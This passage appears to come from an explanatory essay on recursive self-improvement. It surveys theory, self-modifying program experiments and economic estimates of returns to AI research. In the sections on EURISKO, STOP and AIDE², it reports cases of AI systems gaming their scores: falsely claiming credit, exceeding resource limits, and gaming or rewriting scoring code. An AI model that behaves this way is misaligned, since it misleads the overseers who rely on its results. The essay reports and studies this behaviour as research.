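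A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. Sunehag describes a similar S-shaped pattern, in which progress is slow while a new method develops, speeds up as its use expands, and slows again as opportunities run short.

Sharing ideas can also make gains compound across companies when they would fade within each company alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two similar companies leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there and 0.3 at its rival. Each company alone has a reproduction number of 0.8, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1. A company that measured only its own loop would therefore underestimate the chance of acceleration across the industry.

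### Whether faster thinking is greater intelligence

The model of *r* treats doubling an AI's thinking speed, doubling the number of AIs, and doubling an AI's research ability as equivalent, although they are different improvements. Chalmers did not count extra speed as extra intelligence, but noted that the two could reinforce each other. If a machine takes two years to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast, the next successor takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years.

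Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argued that an explosion in speed is not necessarily an explosion in intelligence. He imagined a virtual world whose inhabitants and surroundings speed up equally. The inhabitants wouldn't notice any change, except that the world outside would seem to slow down. They would make the same decisions as before, only sooner by an outside clock.

If a thinker speeds up but the world around it does not, it has more time to think about each event, which should lead to better decisions. But it also receives less new information for each hour of thought. For example, an AI researcher that thinks 100 times as fast has, by its own clock, 100 times as long to plan an experiment, but also waits 100 times as long for the result. Hutter suspected there might be a limit to what any thinker can do with a fixed amount of information.

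In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang uses the history of DNA research to question the value of speed. James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after they published the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people made the later breakthroughs. AI versions of the two men running at 100 times normal speed would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

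Yudkowsky expected more from speed. In about 21 hours, a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. He thought faster minds were generally more useful than a larger number of minds, because one fast worker can do the jobs of several slow ones in turn, while some jobs can't be split between workers. But he ranked better-designed minds above both. For self-improvement, whether a faster AI finds the next improvement sooner matters more than whether people call it more intelligent.

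Intelligence may also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player never loses, and extra intelligence or speed can't improve on that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far too much computing. Programs can get closer to it without ever reaching it. Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence more generally, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it on a scale from 0 to 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly.

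A maximum score doesn't settle whether intelligence can explode, because whether gains shrink or grow can depend on the scale. Suppose successive chess programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 out of 1. The second gain is a tenth of the first, so *k* = 0.1. Measured by 1/(1 − score), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, so *k* = 10. Hutter thought the original scale was more plausible for chess, because a program that scores 0.999 is only slightly better than one that scores 0.998. But he also pointed out that a tiny advantage can decide who wins a contest, and he saw no good argument that people are close to the maximum.

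## Experiments with programs that improve themselves

Only an experiment can show whether each improvement makes the next one easier, because a formula shows only what would happen if it did. Researchers have been building programs that change themselves since the late 1970s, and they have measured the recent ones in detail.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built EURISKO, one of the first programs that improve themselves. His earlier program, AM, explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and found less of interest as it moved away from the concepts those heuristics suited. Lenat wanted EURISKO to find new heuristics as well. He stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could change another. For example, if a heuristic usually failed but occasionally did very well, EURISKO tried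 more specialised versions of it. The program also scored how useful each heuristic was.

In 1981, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO designed a fleet of spaceships that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. It won again in 1982 with a different fleet, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat sorted through the program's ideas between runs, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

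One new heuristic in EURISKO quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he set aside a small part that they couldn't modify.

EURISKO eventually stalled. Lenat and John Seely Brown partly explained this in 1984, when they examined why AM had worked. A mathematical concept in AM was often only a few lines of Lisp, and a small change to it often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much more code, and a small change to one usually produced nonsense. Lenat decided that a program needs a great deal of ordinary knowledge before it can discover much by itself, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

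### The Gödel machine

EURISKO could only try a change and see whether it helped. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine described in *Goedel Machines* works on its task while another part of its code searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the machine's own code, its goal and its environment. The machine rewrites its code if it can prove that switching to the new version now would achieve more, on average, than continuing to search. Suppose that one rewrite would raise its expected score by 5 points but block a later rewrite worth 50. Continuing to search would be better, so there is no sound proof in favor of switching, and the machine keeps its current code. Because each proof compares switching with continuing to search, Schmidhuber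 could show that every rewrite is the best choice available, given what the axioms can prove. The machine can also replace its own proof searcher.

Proofs of this kind are hard to obtain for the changes that AI developers care about. A programmer can prove that a new sorting routine always gives the same result as the old one in fewer steps, because sorting has an exact definition. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how developers trained the language model, and a tool that suits one set-up may hinder the model in another. Nobody has axioms that describe these conditions in enough detail to prove that the tool will help.

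Even with good axioms, the search could take far too long. Yampolskiy writes that checking every program up to a given length would find any provable improvement of that length, but isn't feasible. There are about 10²⁴¹ programs of 100 bytes. Some useful rewrites also have no proof. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

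Practical systems therefore test each change on a sample of tasks. Testing is much easier than proving that a change helps, but it only shows how the new version did on those tasks.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

A language model often works inside a harness, which is ordinary code that determines the model's prompts, the tools it can use and what happens to its answers. Changing this code is much cheaper than training a new model, which is why many recent experiments change only the harness.

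Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own source code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a test problem. In this problem, every string of ten bits has a label showing whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd or even number of 1s, but some labels are wrong. A good solution predicts the correct labels of new strings.

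With OpenAI's GPT-4, average performance on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use better search methods, such as keeping several good solutions instead of only the best one. One rewritten improver also beat the original on five other problems without further changes. On one of them, a logic problem called 3-SAT, its solutions scored 75%, while the original's scored 21%.

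With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only three of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. In one case, it proposed randomly replacing text in each program, with a low probability for each line. This did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver, which then had to produce the next version. The same loop can therefore accumulate improvements or damage, depending on the model.

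### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness that together write and edit code. The agent has two tools, which run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent, which examines records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive of agents. The system favours agents that score well and have produced few new versions, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

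The tests came from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. In a separate experiment, the best agent solved 30.7% of Polyglot, up from 14.2%. The improvements included tools for viewing and editing part of a file instead of the whole file. Agents also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

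Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores below come from the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Every change builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
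| Every change builds on the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain, so that much improvement was possible without improving the agent that makes the changes. The other 11 points are evidence that improving that agent also helps. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes.

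The best SWE-bench agent also worked well with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only a little over one point with two Claude models. Many of its changes probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

### Why a high score may lead nowhere

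The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents because Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at changing its own code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. As The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* explains, a less capable agent may have better descendants than a high scorer.

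One reason could be that a test measures what an agent can do now, while later progress also depends on how easy its code is to change. An agent might gain two points by adding special cases that make every later edit harder, or lose two points while reorganising its code in a way that makes later improvements easier. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the score dropped twice along the line of agents that led to the best one.

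The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by how well its clade performs, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its two descendants solve 40% and 45%. Agent B solves only 40%, but its two descendants solve 55% and 60%. The average is 45% for A's clade and about 52% for B's, so B looks like the better agent to modify next.

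A clade with few members might do badly by chance. To allow for this, the system in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that fits its results so far, then expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wider range, so it can still get the highest draw after poor early results.

Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could simulate a Gödel machine. But no one can know a clade's true value before seeing the descendants. In *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues add that estimates of this value depend on the search that produces them.

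### What a frozen model leaves out

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine left the weights of their language models unchanged, which is why Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement. A better harness can improve a model's results, for instance by letting it check its work and try again. But if the model can't find a solution in any of its attempts, arranging the attempts differently won't help.

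Results from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, suggest how much an experiment leaves out when it keeps the model frozen. They ran several models in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 23.6% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5 solved 84.5%. A round of self-improvement added 8.3 points to the small model's score. The gap of 60.9 points between the two models was more than seven times as large, and it came from differences in the models.

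When an experiment of this kind levels off, the system may only have found most of what a better harness can do for that model, so the result isn't evidence that AI research as a whole would level off. Success in improving a harness also isn't evidence that a model could train a better successor. A program can test a new harness in hours, but training a large model takes much more time and compute, so there are fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Zhang and colleagues left out training new models partly because it needs so much compute.

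### Systems that change more than the harness

In their survey, Liu and colleagues classify self-improving systems by what changes and what guides the change. A system may change a single answer, the model's weights, the harness, the environment it practises in, or the improver itself. The feedback may come from people, the environment (for example, whether a program passes its tests), an AI judge, or a judge that also changes over time. The survey arranges this work into seven milestones: refining answers, training the model, changing the harness, creating environments, automating feedback, changing the agent and environment together, and recursive self-improvement.

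Tan and colleagues found that 69% of 45 recent systems rely on feedback that a computer can check. They also identified five fields, including law, history and clinical decision-making, in which models have a good deal of knowledge but no automatic check exists for the practical work.

Some recent systems change the model's weights. In Self-Play SWE-RL, one model alternates between putting bugs into real code and repairing them, and developers train it further on the results of both tasks. In Frontis-MA1, developers train a model on the results of running its own programs to make it better at writing, debugging and improving machine-learning code.

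But a change to the weights doesn't always make a system better at improving itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* gives the example of MAML, a 2017 method that uses a fixed rule to learn good starting weights for new tasks. AI4AI-Bench tests something closer to recursive self-improvement. It measures whether agents can change a training algorithm in a way that also improves later training runs, according to *NeoHorse-1* (2026).

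Tan and colleagues' system, MetaRSI-v1, can change its training data, harness and weights. If an agent often reports that it has finished without checking its work, the system can add a reminder to the harness, collect examples in which the agent does check, train the model on them, and then delete the reminder if the model now checks its work without it. The order matters because examples collected before a change may not reflect how the agent behaves after it. A scheduler chooses what to change next, and the system can't edit the tests that determine the final score.

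The model does all of this work itself, without help from a stronger model. A first round raised the small Qwen model's average score by 10.9 points across four sets of coding, science and mathematics problems. With the same budget, changing only the data added 2.8 points, changing only the weights added 3.9, and changing only the harness added 6.6. Changing all three in an order that people chose in advance added 7.3.

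### Whether a later improver does better

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the system had become better at improving itself. After the first round, they revised the improver automatically, using a record of what had and hadn't worked. They then gave the original and revised improvers the same starting system and budget. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. After five rounds, the total gain was 20.7 points with the original improver and 26.2 with one that the system kept revising.

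This is the best evidence so far that a later improver can do better than an earlier one, because both started from the same place. But the gains still shrank, and by the fifth round the original improver added 0.7 points and the revised one 1.4. The factor *k*, each gain divided by the one before, averaged about 0.5 for the original and 0.6 for the revised improver. If those ratios continued, the original's total would level off near 21 points and the revised one's near 28.

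Tan and colleagues counted the effort of revising the improver separately, so the comparison overstates the gain per unit of total effort. The system was also not fully recursive, because the rules for revising the improver never changed.

They then tested a version that changed only the harness, using six of the strongest available models. The average Terminal-Bench score rose from 80.0% to 87.3% in the first round, then to 90.1% and 91.3% in the next two. The gains shrank partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise, but the share of remaining failures that each round removed also fell, from about 37% to 22% and then 12%.

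Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a similar test with less clear results. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the harness of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and designing algorithms. Over eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. A commercial agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four sets of tasks not used in the search.

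The commercial agent had proposed all of those rewrites, so the rising score didn't show that the improver was getting better. Srikanth and colleagues therefore replaced it with an improved agent, in what they call an ignition test. Both agents started from the same code and made three runs of 50 steps each. On average, the improved agent reached 0.780 and the commercial agent 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the commercial agent, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster.

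| System | What could change | What stayed fixed | Evidence that a later improver was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | The language model | Improved improvers did better on other problems |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's harness | The language model and the rules for picking agents | Full system beat a fixed improver, 50% to 39% |
| AIDE² | The research agent's harness | The language models and, in the main run, the improver | Inconclusive |
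| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, harness, weights and improver | The final tests and the rules for revising the improver | Revised improver gained 7.2 points, original gained 4.9 |

These experiments show that a program can improve itself several times in a row, and that the part that makes the improvements can also get better. None shows gains that keep growing from round to round. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger agent is not necessarily better at making improvements, so researchers have to compare improvers directly.

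### Overfitting to the test

A system that picks the best of many versions will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose 80 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task. On a test of 60 tasks, the top scorer will typically get about 65%. If the system builds on that agent, it may keep a change that did nothing or even made the agent worse.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot fit this pattern. The starting agent solved about 14% of both the 50 tasks used to choose agents and the full set. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks but only 30.7% of the full set, an improvement of 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks and 16.5 on the full set.

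AIDE² reduces the problem by choosing agents according to their results on data they can't see. This helps less if the system keeps reusing the same hidden data, because each choice reveals a little about it. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also used tasks that had never influenced the search.

### Gaming the score

A program can also get a higher score without doing what its designers wanted, as EURISKO's heuristic did when it claimed credit for discoveries it had not made. In an early version of STOP, one solution arranged its predictions incorrectly, and the scoring program reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. This can happen if the scoring program compares every prediction with every label. With 100 predictions and 100 labels, it makes 10,000 comparisons, and if half of them match, dividing by 100 gives an accuracy of 5,000%.

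This can happen without any program intending to cheat. Zelikman and colleagues found that when they didn't strictly enforce the limits on an improver's resources, most new versions stayed within them at first. But the versions that ignored them scored higher, so the system kept those.

Selection doesn't always make gaming more common. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up small programs used in training neural networks, and checked whether the improvement survived in an actual training run. The starting agent gamed the speed test in 55% of cases, and the final agent in 32%. AIDE² had not selected for less gaming, though it had chosen agents by their results on data they couldn't see. The final agent also repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The fix was useful, but it meant that a rewrite had been able to change how the system scored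 agents.

### Loss of variety

If a system always builds on its best version, it may miss a better approach that starts out worse. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, building only on the best agent lowered the SWE-bench score by about ten points. Keeping only the latest working agent lowered it even more, because one bad change could hold back everything after it.

The starting agent in AIDE² had a similar problem when it searched for solutions. It kept refining the highest-scoring one, so nearly all its later attempts came from a single draft. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, including cautious changes, complete rewrites and combinations of several solutions. Every five steps, it also tried to improve the best solution with a different strategy. Some attempts went to weaker ideas as a result, but the agent had alternatives when its main approach stopped working.

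### Training on its own output

A model can also lose variety by training on text that it or an earlier model wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse. They trained a language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Later models got worse and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

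Rare things tend to disappear first. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of ordinary text, a sample of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the word will never use it, so no later model in the series can learn it either. The same can happen to unusual facts and ways of solving problems. Each model also adds its own mistakes to the text that the next one learns from.

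Later work found that the outcome depends on whether the older data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyzed a simple mathematical model in which errors kept growing if each generation's data replaced the previous data, but stayed below a fixed limit if it was added to the real data and all the earlier output. However, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a very small share of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. Both results can be true, because errors that stay below a limit may still stop falling.

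Another approach is to check the output before training on it. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the cases in which it reached the right answer. If it gets 200 of 1,000 problems right, it can train on only those 200, so its training examples are better on average than its ordinary output. The check adds information the model didn't have about which answers were correct. Genewein and colleagues think that data from simulations and from acting in the real world may help AI developers get past a shortage of good human text.

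A model can pass a check by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning, and a problem it never solves gives it no correct examples to learn from. Tan and colleagues argue that a system working only with its own output can at best make fuller use of the abilities it already has.

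## How strong the returns to AI research are

Each experiment on self-improving programs covered only a small part of AI development. AI companies and universities have used growing numbers of people and chips to improve AI software for more than a decade. That broader history gives a rough value for *r*, the returns to research. Once AI does all the research, *r* has to be above 1 for progress to keep speeding up. Even if *r* is high, a shortage of compute could hold progress back.

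### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The best general evidence for scepticism comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth in several industries with the research behind it. They found that doubling computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this work that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors needs ever more research.

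But ideas can get harder to find while *r* stays above 1. Over about 40 years, chip density doubled roughly 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so *r* was nearly 5. This didn't cause an explosion, because better chips couldn't do the work of chip engineers. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of only about 0.3. Because *r* varies so much between fields, estimating it for AI requires data about AI.

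François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that science is already a self-improving system, since scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments and computers. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he thought physics had advanced only about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He expected the same pattern in any large research effort, because the easy discoveries are made first, newcomers need longer to learn what is already known, and researchers find it harder to keep up with one another's work.

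A new copy of an AI researcher wouldn't need years of training, though the easy discoveries would still run out. The feedback in Chollet's example is also much weaker than it could be in AI, because a discovery in physics rarely produces more physicists, while more efficient AI software lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Besides the falling productivity of research, he points to bottlenecks, physical limits and how slowly ability improves as computing power grows. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains. He also argues that it is an extraordinary claim that growth in intelligence will accelerate for a long period, and that this claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

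Thorstad is right about the burden of proof for claims of growth over many orders of magnitude, but a claim of a few years of very fast progress is weaker and needs less evidence. Progress can also accelerate when ability rises only steadily. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds five points to an AI's test score, and that five more points let the AI do twice as much research. Research output then doubles every time computing power does, though the score rises by only five points.

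### Estimates for AI software

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has made the most widely used estimates of *r* for software. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by its researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, sets out the methods, which basically count how many times software efficiency doubled each time the number of researchers doubled. The estimate for computer vision, in which AI learns to interpret images, was about 1.4. Estimates for different kinds of software range from below 1 to above 1, with wide margins of error.

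Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on Epoch's work in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then adjusted the figure of 1.4 step by step in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*:

| Step | *r* after this step |
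|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the greater ability of models trained with the saved compute | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Stop the growth of compute for experiments | 3 |
| Stop the growth of compute for training runs | 1.7 |
| Allow for fewer easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The largest increase comes from assuming that software that halves the cost of training is worth more than having twice as many copies of the same AI. A company can spend the saving on training a more capable model, so Davidson and Houlden count the halving as two doublings of software instead of one. The sources for this figure are rough. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 would give a final *r* of about 1.0, which is right on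 the threshold, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5, which is clearly above it.

Davidson and Houlden's largest reduction to their estimate accounts for growth in the size of training runs. As compute grew, researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't do if compute stayed fixed. Epoch found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months. OpenAI, which measured the compute needed for one fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied their estimate by 9/16.

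Their final range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. This gives a nearly 60% chance that *r* is above 1, but that figure follows from where they centred the range and how wide they made it.

### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden used their range in a simulation of a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute stays constant. They assumed that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that software could improve by a factor of between a million and 10 million billion before reaching its limits. They estimated those limits by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how much better than a brain a learning system could be.

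| Progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here includes gains from both software and growing compute. Davidson and Houlden attributed half of recent progress to software, so without compute growth, it takes six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

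The first result, three years of overall progress in one year, could happen even with *r* = 1. If software progress became eight times as fast, it would stay at that speed, and one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. Ten years of overall progress in one year would need a larger initial jump or continued acceleration, and software would also have to be far from its limits.

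Evidence for the initial jump is thin. Five AI researchers guessed that overall progress in this scenario would be between 2 and 20 times faster. Asking separately about each source of the speed-up produced higher guesses. Less capable AI might also find many of the easy improvements before a company automates all its research. Davidson and Houlden tested a version with a gradual build-up and reached similar conclusions, though they warned against trusting the exact numbers.

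### What faster software progress implies

Many estimates of *r* for language models used a 2024 finding by Epoch researchers that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. Newer estimates show a faster decline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many AI tests on a single scale and compared models' abilities with their training compute. It found that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families.

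*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, gave a still higher estimate. It found that the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could then match them with far less compute, even if algorithms at the frontier had not improved as much.

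The differences in *r* are proportionally smaller than the differences between these numbers, because *r* is measured in doublings. A threefold improvement is about 1.6 doublings, a sixfold improvement about 2.6 and a tenfold improvement about 3.3. If research input grows at the same rate in each case, raising the improvement from threefold to sixfold a year increases *r* by about 60%, and raising it from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles *r*.

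This could change the conclusion that Cunningham and colleagues reached about today's feedback loop. They took both software efficiency and research input to triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling software efficiency does the same. With *r* = 1, acceleration sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain also roughly doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

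Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point. The score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with an AI of this period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The table below repeats the calculation with faster software progress, while research input still triples each year.

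| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | *r* | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If progress were sixfold a year, the loop would be close to sustaining itself, and at tenfold it would be past the threshold. But the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster work by engineers does not raise total research effort by the same factor. Research input may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input now grows sixfold each year as well, *r* goes back to 1. Estimating the returns to research therefore requires knowing how fast input is growing as well as how fast progress is.

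### Whether compute limits the pace

Sceptics argue that compute could limit AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million AI researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. As the remaining improvements get harder to find, each one might also take more experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the argument with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

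*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour. The number *α* sets the relative weight of the two inputs, and Forethought uses 0.5. The number *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*), so it is 1 when *ρ* = 0 and below 1 when *ρ* is negative.

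Suppose that compute stays at 1 and *ρ* is −0.2. With labour also at 1, the pace is 1. If labour rises to 1,000, *L*^*ρ* falls to 0.25, so the pace is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25)^(−5), or about 10. As labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−5) = 32. With *ρ* = 0, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute, which has no ceiling.

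| Research labour | Pace with *ρ* = −0.4 | Pace with *ρ* = −0.2 | Pace with *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

When the pace of research is near its ceiling, better AI barely increases it. Each further doubling of software still takes more research than the last, so progress slows even if *r* would otherwise have been high enough for progress to accelerate.

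Epoch researchers used *ρ* = −0.4 in their objection, a value from a study of American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of roughly 2 to 100.

Forethought doubts that these values apply to AI research. They mostly come from cases in which the ratio of labour to machinery changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. Over longer periods, firms can reorganise their work to make better use of plentiful labour, and estimates of *ρ* tend to be closer to zero.

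Software progress can also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same compute. This would help less if the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which get bigger as AI advances. The number of such experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips, but algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed down as a result.

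Some AI researchers have guessed that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. The formula predicts a slowdown of about 70% with *ρ* at either −0.2 or 0, so researchers may depend on compute less than the formula implies. But people who lose compute can drop their least useful experiments first, and a company with a thousand times as many researchers may already have dropped those.

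Forethought's best guess is that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, the 900-fold increase in research labour in Davidson and Houlden's simulation would speed up progress about tenfold, close to their median of eight. Compute would therefore limit the later stages much more than the beginning. Effective training compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that it rises 100,000-fold within a year with no extra hardware.

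### What companies' spending shows

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data from AI companies instead of factories. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, though not every company in every year. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and companies respond by using four times as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 1.5 times as much, it is about 0.6.

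Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour of 2.58 when they measured compute by the number of calculations. The estimate was high because calculations had become much cheaper relative to wages and companies had bought far more of them per researcher. An elasticity above 1 means that research labour could replace compute well enough to keep limited compute from putting a ceiling on progress.

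Their other calculation measured compute by the number of experiments as large as a leading model's training run. These experiments had become more expensive because models grew faster than the price of computation fell, but companies kept paying for them instead of relying on more researchers. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but within the margin of error of zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments of this size.

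Whitfill and Wu preferred the result with frontier-sized experiments, but the data behind it are weak. They knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024 and assumed it was the same at every company in every year. This is close to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed and so could not have responded to prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Whether compute is a bottleneck depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

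### Improvements that need scale

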